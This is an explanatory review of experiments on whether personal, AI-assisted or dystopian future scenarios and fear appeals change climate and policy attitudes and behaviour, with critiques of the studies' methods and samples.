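In the expert story about science, an experimental therapy cured a girl's cancer. Its readers had just read about science succeeding, while the co-writers had just described how cuts made them ill. The questionnaire then asked both groups how clearly they could imagine cuts to science funding affecting them personally. The co-writers would have found this easier to imagine even if their stories had been about a stranger.

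The comparison is fairer for satellites, since the expert story, which came from a NATO workshop, also described a cyberattack and its consequences. The advantage in closeness was about the same as in the first experiment, which suggests that the mismatch there doesn't explain everything. But the co-writers still wrote with AI help and put themselves in the story, while the others read about people they didn't know. Neither experiment had anyone co-write a story about a stranger, so we don't know how much of the effect came from the personal details.

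Participants also answered all the questions right after writing. The effect of climate fiction had mostly faded within a month, and there is no evidence yet on whether the effects of these stories last longer.

### "Too doomsday to be believable"

Participants' complaints show some drawbacks of making a story specific. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was among both the features people praised most often and those they criticised most often. Some thought no cancer patient would wait that long, and others accepted the wait but didn't believe that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were about plausibility. One participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable" and doubted that everything would fall apart within hours. Attitudes towards satellites still shifted a good deal on average, so these doubts may have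 limited the effect but didn't prevent it.

A story that people write themselves can go wrong in ways that a fixed one can't. A participant may steer the story towards a complaint too mild for a 14-month wait to make sense. The software may also guess wrongly about someone's life, as when it gave one person a suggestion about phoning an aunt who had died.

A more serious problem for campaigners is that personal troubles can distract people from the policy. In the science experiment, about one complaint in eight came from people who had become absorbed in their own troubles and stopped thinking about funding. For example, a woman who writes about her failing health may end up wanting a better doctor but have no opinion on research grants. In the satellite experiment, about one in six complained that the story dwelt on their difficulties without explaining how the attack caused them or how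 anyone could prevent it.

### Letters from a child in 2050

Powdthavee and colleagues also used AI to personalise the future, but their participants only read the result. The 1,654 American parents in the final sample each received two accounts of 2050, one in which the public had supported climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. One group received both accounts as dry lists of facts, another as letters from an unnamed person in 2050, and a third as letters from their own child, which the AI personalised with the child's name, age and location.

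In a sample pair of letters, a 35-year-old called Pat writes to "dad" from Boston. In the hopeful letter, Pat got married under trees from a reforestation project. In the bleak one, the guests had to stay indoors because of the air quality, and the forest where the couple had hoped to marry had burned down in 2039.

Parents who read letters felt more empathy for people living in 2050 than those who read the factual report. Empathy averaged 5.90 for the stranger's letters, 5.81 for the child's and 5.28 for the report. The letters made no difference to support for the climate policies, which averaged 5.78 on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters, 5.73 for the child's and 5.78 for the report. When parents could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, 50% of those who read the stranger's letters donated, as did 51% of those who read the child's and 46% of those who read the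 report, but chance could explain those gaps. The letters also didn't make parents less inclined to think climate change would mostly affect people they didn't know. A letter from one's own child did no better than a letter from a stranger on any of these measures.

Compared with the report, the letters had the unwanted effect of making the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letters and 0.30 for the child's. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. It is still surprising, because Carroll's election experiment would suggest that a vivid account of a good future makes it seem more likely.

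The text of the letters suggests two explanations, though neither has been tested. First, the hopeful letter may have been too optimistic. It described nearly free solar power and butterflies in a former dustbowl, and parents rated the child's letters only 4.55 out of 7 for realism. Second, the bleak letter explained in detail how the policies failed, with oil companies spreading misinformation and politicians reversing their promises, whereas the report mostly listed the outcomes. A parent who has just read exactly how a plan fails may find it harder to imagine it succeeding.

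### The parents who didn't read both accounts

One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers analysed only parents who had opened both accounts of 2050. Of the 3,000 parents recruited, 2,422 passed the quality checks, and 1,654 of those had opened both accounts. That left 659 parents in the report group, 515 in the stranger's-letter group and 480 in the child's-letter group.

Powdthavee and colleagues don't give the size of each group before this step. If random assignment split the 2,422 parents evenly, into groups of about 807, roughly 82% of the report group stayed in the analysis, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter groups. The letters were much longer than the lists, which probably explains why more people skipped them.

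Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if nobody drops out. The parents who read both long letters may have been more patient, or more interested in the climate, than those who read both short lists. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each group begins with 100 committed parents, who rate the policies at 6.5, and 100 others, who rate them at 4.5, and the letters change nobody's mind.

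| | Committed parents who stay | Others who stay | Average support among those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 90 | 74 | 5.60 |
| Letters | 75 | 48 | 5.72 |

The letters would appear to raise support by 0.12 points because more of the less committed parents had dropped out. If that happened in the real experiment, the finding of no effect could hide a small harmful effect. The bias could also run the other way, for example if committed parents found the bleak letter too upsetting to open. A bias of this size is too small to explain the rise in empathy of about 0.6 points.

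The parents who stayed were similar across the three groups in income, education and politics, which is reassuring. But the researchers had asked only for demographic details before the messages, so they couldn't check whether the groups had been equally concerned about the climate. They had announced the exclusion in advance, which rules out their having chosen it to get a particular result, but doesn't make the groups comparable again. An analysis of all 2,422 parents would have kept the benefit of random assignment. It would also have shown what happens when a campaign sends people letters that some of them won't finish, which is a more practical question.

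### Why the results differ

The three experiments seem to disagree about whether personal scenarios work, but they tested rather different things.

| | Imagining oneself in a bad future | The As-If Machine | Letters from 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants did | Imagined and wrote | Wrote with AI suggestions | Read |
| What the comparison group did | Nothing | Read another story or wrote about something else | Read a factual report on the same two futures |
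| Topic | Climate change | Science funding or satellites | Climate change |
| Futures | One bad | One bad | One good and one bad |
| Main outcome | Intentions | Policy attitudes | Policy support and a donation |
| Result | Increase | Increase, mostly for satellites | No detectable change |

The comparison groups are probably the most important difference. The letters were compared with a report that already described a good and a bad 2050, while imagining a disaster was compared with doing nothing. If the report raised support for climate policy, letters that worked equally well would seem to have no effect. The letters might have looked better if Powdthavee and colleagues had included a group that read nothing, although average support of nearly 6 out of 7 left limited room for improvement.

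Writing a scene may also work better than reading one. People who write their own scene choose details they find believable and have to work out what they would do. In the satellite experiment, nearly a quarter of the substantive answers about what had worked mentioned this kind of rehearsal. Parents who received a finished letter could skim it. None of the experiments compared writing a personal scene with reading the same one, so this is still a guess.

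The conflicting results on distance are easier to reconcile because the studies measured different things. Sinclair and colleagues measured how distant climate change as a whole seemed in time, in space and socially, and Powdthavee and colleagues asked whether it would mostly affect people the parents didn't know. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked whether participants could imagine effects on themselves and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives, so their measure of "closeness" is much nearer to personal relevance than to distance. Someone can picture a cyberattack ruining their evening, or a heatwave killing their garden, and still believe the worst will happen to other people.

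### Making false threats feel personal

Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that makes a real risk feel personal can do the same for an invented one. Their software is free to download, and anyone can create a new scenario by editing a text file. Their example is a day on which gravity stops. A form asks each user which floor they live on and how they travel to work, and the agents then set the story in that user's morning.

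A politician who wanted a bigger police budget could try to win support by inviting residents to help write a story about a burglary at their own address, even if burglary in their town had been falling for years. A story about zero gravity wouldn't affect how anyone votes.

Some of the features that make the system persuasive would also help a dishonest user. The software never presents the policy argument. Participants write the events and draw the conclusion themselves, so they have no message to argue with. In the science experiment, the system worked best on people who knew least about the topic, who are also the least likely to notice a false claim. The form can collect somebody's health worries, so a dishonest user could tailor the threat to that person's fears.

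Imagined events can also affect memory. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* describes research since the mid-1990s in which people who imagined an event became more inclined to think it had happened to them, and some developed detailed false memories. A resident who has written about a broken window and an empty jewellery box might later half remember hearing about a burglary like that nearby.

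Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that their system is less dangerous than AI-written propaganda that people only read, because participants write the story and can reject every suggestion. They also told participants the general scenario beforehand. However, they note that someone else could leave out that warning and steer the story harder, and they cite earlier work in which a writing assistant with a hidden bias shifted people's attitudes. Feeling in control of the story may not protect people much, since in the two experiments it was barely related to their attitudes afterwards.

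The researchers' own scenario shows how easily even well-meaning writers can include invented details. In the science story, a scheduler says that the hospital now trains 40% fewer specialists and that the wait is 14 months. Participants could not tell whether those numbers came from a real hospital.

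## Does a risk that feels closer lead people to act?

Campaigners who make future scenarios count on the viewer to feel that a risk is close, take it more seriously, support a policy or make a plan, and finally do something that takes time or money. Most experiments test only one or two of these steps, often on a few hundred people. Several megastudies since 2024 have followed the sequence much further, with tens of thousands of participants, and the effects they found mostly shrink as the action requires more time or money.

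### Eleven exercises in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, analysed the answers of 59,440 people in 63 countries. Participants did one of 11 short exercises or, in the control group, read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Three of the exercises are much like future scenarios.

In the distance exercise, participants read that climate change already affects every region of the world, then read about two recent disasters in their own region. For Americans, these included the 2021 heatwave and hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Participants ticked the parts of life they thought climate change affected, from farming to mental health, and learned that the correct answer was all of them. Then they wrote about how climate change would affect their family, friends and community, as if it were happening today.

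In the negative-emotion exercise, people read a frightening illustrated text. It said that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and melting glaciers was "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors a young adult might live to see.

In the letter exercise, people thought of a child under five and wrote a letter for that child to find in about 2055. Their task was to describe what they had done, and still wanted to do, to leave the child a healthy planet.

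Everyone then rated four statements about climate change and nine climate policies from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. In the last task, participants could check up to eight pages of numbers. Each page they completed paid for a real tree.

Each of the three exercises did better than the other ten on one outcome.

| Exercise | Outcome | Gain over the control group | 94% credible range |
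|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Belief in climate change | 2.3 points | 1.6 to 2.9 |
| Letter | Support for climate policy | 2.6 points | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| Negative emotion | Willingness to share the post | 12.1 points | 9.8 to 14.6 |

The gain in belief is small partly because belief already averaged about 86 out of 100. The 2.3-point gain is roughly a sixth of the increase that was possible. The distance exercise had the most effect on people who were unsure about climate change. The negative-emotion exercise seems to have reduced support for policy among people whose belief was low or middling, although the researchers had to estimate everyone's initial belief from answers given after the exercise.

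It is less clear whether closeness produced these gains. The researchers didn't ask participants how near climate change felt, so nobody knows whether the distance exercise made it feel nearer. The exercise also taught people about local disasters, which could strengthen belief by itself. The letter-writers had just described themselves as people who do their best for the planet, and may have supported the policies partly to be consistent with that description.

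All three exercises also reduced tree planting.

### Why did people plant fewer trees?

Some of the researchers offered an explanation in the Scientific American opinion article *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*. They argued that frightening messages can make people feel helpless, because one person's efforts seem futile against such a huge problem. Critics of dystopian scenarios have a similar fear.

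But Vlasceanu and colleagues discuss a more mundane explanation in the study, which the article doesn't mention. The exercises that reduced planting also took the longest. People had signed up for a survey of about 15 minutes, and the tree task came last, so someone who had spent several minutes on a letter had less time and patience left for pages of numbers than someone who had glanced at a page of Dickens.

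This can matter even if only a few people run out of patience. In a hypothetical group where one participant in ten stops three pages earlier than they otherwise would have, the average falls by 0.3 pages, even though nobody feels less hopeful.

A fourth exercise, a flier inviting people to join their fellow citizens in cutting emissions, also reduced planting. The flier seems unlikely to have made anyone feel helpless, but it came with 15 questions, so it also took a while.

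Vlasceanu and colleagues ran an exploratory analysis that adjusted for the time people had spent on their exercise. Some exercises still appeared to reduce planting, but five now appeared to increase it, including a simple pie chart showing that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This supports the idea that the time the exercises took was part of the reason they had appeared to reduce planting.

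The adjusted figures are still not the true effects of the exercises. Participants were randomly assigned to an exercise but chose how long to spend on it. Those who spent longer on the letter may be more conscientious, and conscientious people probably also finish more pages of numbers. Adjusting for time therefore compares different kinds of people. It also compares the exercises at lengths they seldom had, since control participants could move on after ten seconds, which is too short to write a letter.

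Another possibility is that people who had just endorsed climate policies felt they had already done enough. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt this, because the people who supported policies most also planted the most trees. But that pattern doesn't rule this out, since keen environmentalists will tend to do more of everything, even if each of them does a little less after endorsing a carbon tax.

Fatalism remains a possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they thought a bad outcome was inevitable. The distance and letter exercises also increased support for climate policy, which would be surprising if participants were fatalistic. A person can doubt that planting eight trees would achieve much and still believe that a carbon tax would.

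### The same exercises with time held constant

A later experiment removed the time problem. Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, gave people in six of the countries another task after the main survey. In each of 24 rounds, participants could rest for ten seconds and earn three credits for a charity, or spend the same ten seconds clicking boxes quickly to earn up to 20. Resting therefore saved effort but no time. Half the rounds benefited a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and half benefited one that provides food to prevent starvation.

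People in the control group worked harder for the food charity than for the climate. The distance exercise removed this preference, raising the share of rounds in which people chose to work for the climate, relative to food, by about 3.5 percentage points. The negative-emotion exercise raised it by about 3.1 points, and the letter had no reliable effect.

The researchers also estimated how much effort put each person off, using a model in which

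value of working = reward − *K* × effort

A person with a high *K* needs a large reward before work seems worthwhile. Each participant had one *K* for the climate and another for food. The distance exercise lowered the climate *K* relative to the food *K*, but the negative-emotion exercise had no reliable effect on this measure.

That difference matters because the researchers tested 11 exercises, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. The effect of the distance exercise on *K* is too clear to dismiss as a false alarm, since chance would produce an effect that large less than once in a thousand experiments. The effect of the frightening text could well be a false alarm.

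The result for distance is the best evidence so far that an exercise of this kind can increase effort, but it has weaknesses. The researchers measured effort for the climate relative to effort for food, so the gap would also change if people worked less for the food charity. Cutler and colleagues also excluded almost half of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task, for misunderstanding the instructions or missing too many rounds. They suspect that such exclusions partly explain why their results look better than those for tree planting. The distance exercise may increase effort mainly among people who are paying attention. The task was also only clicking boxes for ten seconds, which is very different from an action like insulating a loft.

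### From attitudes to donations

Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten of these messages on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the study plan before the results were known, so publication did not depend on them. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points and worked about equally well across party lines. None increased donations to environmental causes.

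Voelkel doesn't expect much from any single message, and in Stanford GSB's *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* compared the messages to a session of physical therapy, which doesn't fix the problem for good but shows what would have to change.

Even if attitudes do cause behaviour, messages that shift attitudes slightly should have only tiny effects on behaviour. In Cutler's experiment, the correlation between belief in climate change and motivation to work for the climate charity was only 0.20. If belief causes that motivation, a message that strengthens belief by 0.1 SD should raise motivation by 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.02 SD. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and the 63-country study had about 5,000.

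Belief may therefore influence behaviour even when a study finds no effect on behaviour. But the null result does mean that a campaigner who can move people's beliefs by only a point or two shouldn't expect to raise much money.

Americans show the same gap between attitudes and behaviour even when nobody has tried to persuade them. In the control group of *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), 68% of people were likely to commit to supporting climate-friendly politicians and 65% to attending climate marches. When they could act immediately, 41% wrote a letter to their representative, 22% said they had signed up for a climate group's newsletter and 19% said they had signed a petition.

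### Telling people that campaigns succeed

Goldwert and colleagues tested 17 exercises on 31,324 Americans. The control group watched a five-minute video about tying knots, which took about as long as the exercises, so the study largely avoided the problem of groups spending unequal amounts of time.

The most consistent gains came from an exercise that combined collective efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part, and had little to do with distance. It described the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, and credited it with helping to bring about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large US climate law of 2022. It also told people that taking action would make them happier and help them form deep connections with others, and asked them to write about such experiences.

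This exercise raised public advocacy, such as sharing a video or committing to march, by 10 percentage points. The effect was 0.30 SD, which means a randomly chosen person who did the exercise has a 58% chance of scoring higher than one who watched the knots. The exercise also raised political advocacy, such as signing a petition, by 6 points.

These are large effects for a five-minute exercise, but some participants may have simply been following the text's suggestions. It praised people for contacting officials, donating and demonstrating, and the researchers then offered participants the chance to do those same things.

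The exercise also didn't perform best on every outcome. The table shows what performed best on two outcomes that required people to act rather than promise to.

| Behaviour | Most effective exercise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a representative | Presenting climate action as patriotic and climate change as a threat to the American way of life | Odds 27% higher than in the control group |
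| Donating to an environmental group | Presenting America's natural wonders as pure and sacred | 0.18 SD more than in the control group |

In the control group, 41% would write a letter, so odds 27% higher mean about 47% would. The donation result seems to conflict with Voelkel's, but the two studies used different messages. Goldwert's participants were also giving away money the researchers had provided, which is easier than giving one's own.

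The exercise closest to a personal scenario also did fairly well. It corrected people's ideas about what climate change would cost American households, then had them write about the problem most likely to disrupt their own lives. It raised commitments to fly less and eat less beef by 6 points, the largest increase, and increased advocacy too. But participants were also told that the larger victories come from acting together, so personal relevance may not explain the whole effect.

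Writing a letter to a child, the exercise that most increased policy support in the 63-country study, also increased financial advocacy and lifestyle commitments but not political advocacy. This may be because a parent can finish the letter wanting a better world for the child without knowing whom to contact.

Task order may also help explain the tree-planting result. Goldwert and colleagues offered the opportunities to act in random order and found that participants did less and less as they went on. In the 63-country study, the tree task always came last, when participants would have been most tired.

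The effects may not last. The researchers contacted everyone again two weeks later and detected no difference between any exercise group and the control group. But only about a quarter of the participants replied, so the follow-up could easily have missed effects that remained.

### What mediation analysis can show

Researchers often use mediation analysis to study why an exercise makes people act. It divides the effect into two steps. The first, *a*, is how much the exercise changes a possible cause of action, such as closeness or efficacy. The second, *b*, is how much more people do for each extra point on that cause, among people who did the same exercise. The part of the effect attributed to that cause is *a* × *b*. If a scenario raises closeness by 10 points, and each point goes with 0.3 points more support for a policy, closeness would seem to account for 3 points of extra support.

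The researchers randomly assign who sees the scenario, but not who feels close to the risk. The second step, from feeling close to acting, therefore relies on a correlation, with the same weakness as the surveys that linked distance to inaction.

How close a risk feels can correlate strongly with support for action without affecting that support. Suppose general concern about the environment has a correlation of 0.6 with both how close climate change feels and support for climate policy. Even if closeness has no effect on support, the two will have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

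The less accurately the questionnaire measures concern, the less adjusting for it helps. If 30% of the variation in people's concern scores is random error, a correlation of about 0.14 between closeness and support remains after the adjustment. In a survey of 1,000 people, that would look like solid evidence that closeness increases support, even though closeness has no effect in this example.

Goldwert's exploratory mediation analysis suggests that the Sunrise exercise worked mainly by making people believe that they could have an effect. But participants rated their efficacy after the opportunities to act, so acting may have caused the belief. Writing to Congress, for example, may make someone feel more powerful. The team's follow-up experiments are more convincing because they tested the message's two parts, efficacy and positive emotion, separately. Neither worked as well alone as the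 two did together.

Voelkel and colleagues couldn't tell which possible cause mattered, because their most effective messages changed several at once. A scenario about a flooded high street would probably do the same, since it might make people feel closer to the danger, more afraid and better informed.

People may not need to perceive more risk to form stronger intentions to act. In the tournament by Sinclair and colleagues, six exercises strengthened these intentions, but only two of them also raised perceived risk. The other four must have worked in some other way, unless they raised perceived risk by too little to detect.

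### Preparing one's own home

Whether a risk feels close might matter more when people can protect themselves from it. A homeowner who clears dry leaves from the gutters before fire season gets most of the benefit, so knowing that a fire could reach their street is a good reason to do it. It is a weaker reason to give up a flight, because the benefit is shared with eight billion other people and the risk on that street would hardly change.

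Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, tested a local message on 12,985 homeowners in bushfire-prone areas of New South Wales, Australia. In December 2023, just before the height of summer, the homeowners' bank emailed them about protecting their property. For a randomly chosen half, the subject line and heading named the homeowner's suburb. All the emails advised clearing the gutters, maintaining the lawn and removing anything that could fuel a fire.

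Naming the suburb doubled the share of people who clicked on a link to learn more, from 0.48% (31 clicks) to 0.96% (62 clicks), or about one extra click for every 200 emails. The increase is worthwhile because adding the suburb costs the bank almost nothing, but with either version, over 99% of the homeowners didn't click.

The experiment has the great advantage that people didn't know they were in one, so they had no reason to please the researchers. But Nobel and Hiscox didn't measure whether anybody prepared their home, and clicks on the link are a poor guide to that. Some homeowners may click and do nothing, while others may follow the advice in the email without clicking.

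They also didn't ask recipients how close the danger felt. They suggest that naming the suburb reduced psychological distance and appealed to people's attachment to where they live. It may also have made the email look less like an advertisement. Both versions mentioned the suburb further down, in a sentence saying that the property might be in a bushfire-prone area, so everyone who read that far got the same local warning. The difference in clicks must come from seeing the name sooner and more prominently, which seems at least as likely to have caught people's attention as to have changed their sense of the risk.

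The bank didn't send anyone an email about cutting emissions, so the experiment can't show that closeness works better for preparation. A direct comparison would need four emails, two about gutters and two about solar panels, with one of each pair naming the suburb. For now, the idea rests on comparing two experiments that differ in country, outcome and size as well as in the kind of action. In Australia, a local cue doubled a low click rate, whereas Brügger's local text about climate change made British readers no more willing to cut their emissions.

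*Psychological influences and implications for household disaster preparedness*, a systematic review that mostly covers places prone to earthquakes and floods, describes perceived risk as a crucial influence on whether families prepare. But it calls the effect on any particular preparation "diverse and complex". Nobel and Hiscox think their email worked partly because it told homeowners what to do as well as naming a place they cared about. Naming their suburb again may do little to help a family who can see the fire risk but can't afford to replace a flammable roof.

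## Why might a dystopian scenario make people give up?

A family who know their roof could catch fire but can't afford to replace it may stop reading about bushfires, decide the bank is exaggerating the risk, or conclude the house will burn whatever they do. Critics of dystopian scenarios expect similar reactions from people who see a ruined future and feel unable to prevent it. They explain these reactions in several ways, each of which suggests a different remedy.

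| What goes wrong | What people then do | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The danger seems greater than anyone's power to deal with it | Avoid the subject or play the danger down | A step that works |
| The scenario makes the world look unjust | Doubt the science | A solution |
| The suffering is too large to take in | Feel very little | One person's story |
| The message feels like pressure | Resist the advice | A free choice |
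| People hear that it is too late | Stop asking for climate policies | Evidence of what action can still change |

Researchers have tested the first explanation far more than the others, though mostly with messages about health.

### When the danger outweighs the remedy

The first explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes it as one of the most widely applied theories of how frightening messages work.

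1. People judge the threat, which has two parts: severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems small, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems large, they become afraid and look for a way out. They ask whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If efficacy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger, for example by finding out more or protecting themselves.
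4. If the threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the threat as examples.

Suppose a resident watches a scenario in which the river floods their street in 2050, then rates each of the four judgements from 1 to 7. Subtracting the two threat scores from the two efficacy scores gives a rough prediction. The scores here are invented.

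| Scenario | Severity | Susceptibility | Response efficacy | Self-efficacy | Efficacy minus threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, no advice | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 − 11 = −6 |
| Same flood, free barrier for the front door | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 12 − 11 = +1 |
| Deadlier flood, same barrier | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 12 − 14 = −2 |

The model predicts that the resident will try not to think about the first flood but will order a barrier after seeing the second. In the third scenario, the resident trusts the barrier as much as before, but the extra danger leads them to focus on managing their fear again.

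Susceptibility is close to what scenario-makers mean by personal relevance. If Witte is right, a film that makes a flood feel personal makes viewers more likely to avoid thinking about the threat, unless the film also raises their sense of efficacy.

The best objection to the model is that it can explain almost any result afterwards. A point of threat isn't obviously worth the same as a point of efficacy, and the balance depends on how the questions are worded. If the question were whether the barrier would keep out *all* the water, the resident might give it a 4 instead of a 6, and the +1 would become −1. Subtraction also fails for mild threats. A resident shown a scenario about a large puddle might score 5 − 4 = +1 and still have no reason to do anything, so the model's first step is necessary.

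In the model, fatalism is also not simply a reaction to fear. Somebody who copes by insisting that the river will never reach the house is in denial, which is nearly the opposite of fatalism. A fatalistic resident already has very low response efficacy. A scenario could lower response efficacy directly, by showing every attempt to prevent the flood failing, without frightening anyone very much.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

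A "fear appeal" is a message that describes the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its advice. Public health bodies disagree about whether to use fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on 248 separate samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The last column gives the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well.

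| Comparison | Samples | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| On the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

An effect of 0.29 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message had a 58% chance of being closer to its recommendation than one who didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for circumstances in which fear appeals made things worse on average and found none.

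Their results support a weak version of Witte's theory, in which fear works better when the message also offers hope of dealing with the danger. They count against a strong version, in which fear without such hope backfires. Messages that didn't say people could deal with the danger still had a positive effect, though it was only about half as large.

The last row of the table concerns an older idea, that too much fear is harmful in itself. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to frightening topics, which *Appeal to fear in health care* lists as not paying attention, becoming hostile to the person who delivers the message, and avoiding or minimising the threat. Later theorists proposed that moderate fear works best because high fear triggers these defences. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this using only experiments with at least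 three levels of fear, so that "moderate" fell between a lower and a higher level. High fear did about as well as moderate fear, but with only 21 samples, they couldn't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

Results vary widely between individual experiments. In Wong and Cappella's experiment with 555 people, the more frightening message raised intentions by 0.81 SD when paired with strong efficacy information and had no effect when paired with weak information, as Witte would predict. In Wurtele and Maddux's much smaller experiment on exercise, the frightening message worked at least as well with no efficacy information (1.42 SD) as with both kinds (1.22 SD). The main reason to prefer the pooled results is that a campaigner could find a published experiment to support almost any view of fear.

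*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a meta-analysis that supports the sceptics, included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. Across the six that qualified, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 SD. This is a stricter test than most, and it suggests that frightening people without offering a remedy is ineffective, but it doesn't show that doing so makes them give up.

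### What kind of hope matters?

Witte's model treats response efficacy and self-efficacy as equally necessary. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two separately in a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Frightening messages were more effective when they told people that the recommended action worked, for example that a vaccine was the most effective protection against tetanus. Assuring people that they could take the action, or showing them how, made no detectable difference.

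Some of the messages cast doubt on the recommended action, such as one that described breast self-examination as less effective at detecting cancer. Theorists have suggested that frightening people and then telling them the remedy is poor should backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín found no sign that these messages did worse than those that left the action's effectiveness open.

This finding is useful for climate scenarios but difficult to apply to individual action. A writer can honestly describe a flood barrier, or a policy that many countries adopt, as having high response efficacy, but can hardly say the same of one household's decision to skip a flight. This may be one reason the exercise about the Sunrise Movement's successes, which concerned what a group could achieve, did well in the American megastudy.

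The health research should only partly reassure makers of dystopian scenarios. Of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, 202 concerned health, where people who act, such as smokers who quit, get most of the benefit themselves. A fear appeal also recommends an action by definition, even if it gives no information on whether the action works. Many dystopian films recommend nothing, so even the closest comparison in the meta-analysis, fear appeals without an efficacy statement, offers people more guidance than those films do.

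The studies also measured whether people moved towards the recommended action, and weren't designed to measure despair. Someone could book a cancer screening and still lie awake for a week beforehand. Only 71 of the samples included a measure of how afraid people felt.

In some areas, such as vaccination, there is particularly little evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on outcomes like attitudes and intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

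### Does a grim future threaten people's belief in a fair world?

Many people want to believe that the world is basically just and that people mostly get what they deserve. Climate change is hard to reconcile with this belief because it will harm children who did nothing to cause it. According to just-world theory, people who hold the belief strongly can protect it by deciding that the threat isn't real. The theory therefore predicts that a dire message will make people sceptical, mainly those who believe strongly in a just world, and that including a solution in the message will prevent this.

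*Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) reported two experiments that seemed to confirm this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first. The researchers measured how strongly 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, believed in a just world, using statements such as "I am confident that justice always prevails over injustice". Everyone then read an article that opened with facts about global warming. Half the students read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Students with a strong belief in a just world who read about solutions became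 less sceptical.

In the second experiment, researchers tried to change the belief itself in 45 volunteers. According to Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half the volunteers unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", while the others got sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then watched two campaign videos, one of a train speeding towards a small girl and one of anxious children imitating a ticking clock. Afterwards, those who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences were 29% more sceptical than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

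Neither experiment isolates the effect of a dystopian message. The first compared an ending with catastrophe to one with solutions, so the solutions may explain much of the difference. The second compared people with different ideas about justice, but all of them watched the frightening videos.

The samples are also very small. With about 22 people in each group, the second experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 SD, which is very large for a sentence puzzle. The first experiment tested whether the two endings affected strong and weak believers differently. If the students had been split into two halves by belief, each ending would have had about 24 readers from each half. The effect in one half would have to exceed the effect in the other by more than 1 SD for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Experiments this small usually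 overestimate the effects they detect.

Feinberg and Willer came to share some of these doubts. With two colleagues, they proposed a set of replications of their two highly cited experiments in Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*. They called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to be reliable, and noted that public opinion had shifted since then. They planned to recruit 6,860 participants in total, about 48 times as many as in the original experiments. The 2021 paper is only a proposal, so it can't show whether the effect held up.

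Feinberg and Willer also worked on the 2026 megastudy of climate messages by Voelkel and colleagues. Before the main experiment, the team ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that the strategies were persuasive. This suggests that well-known findings about climate messages need to be replicated before campaigners rely on them.

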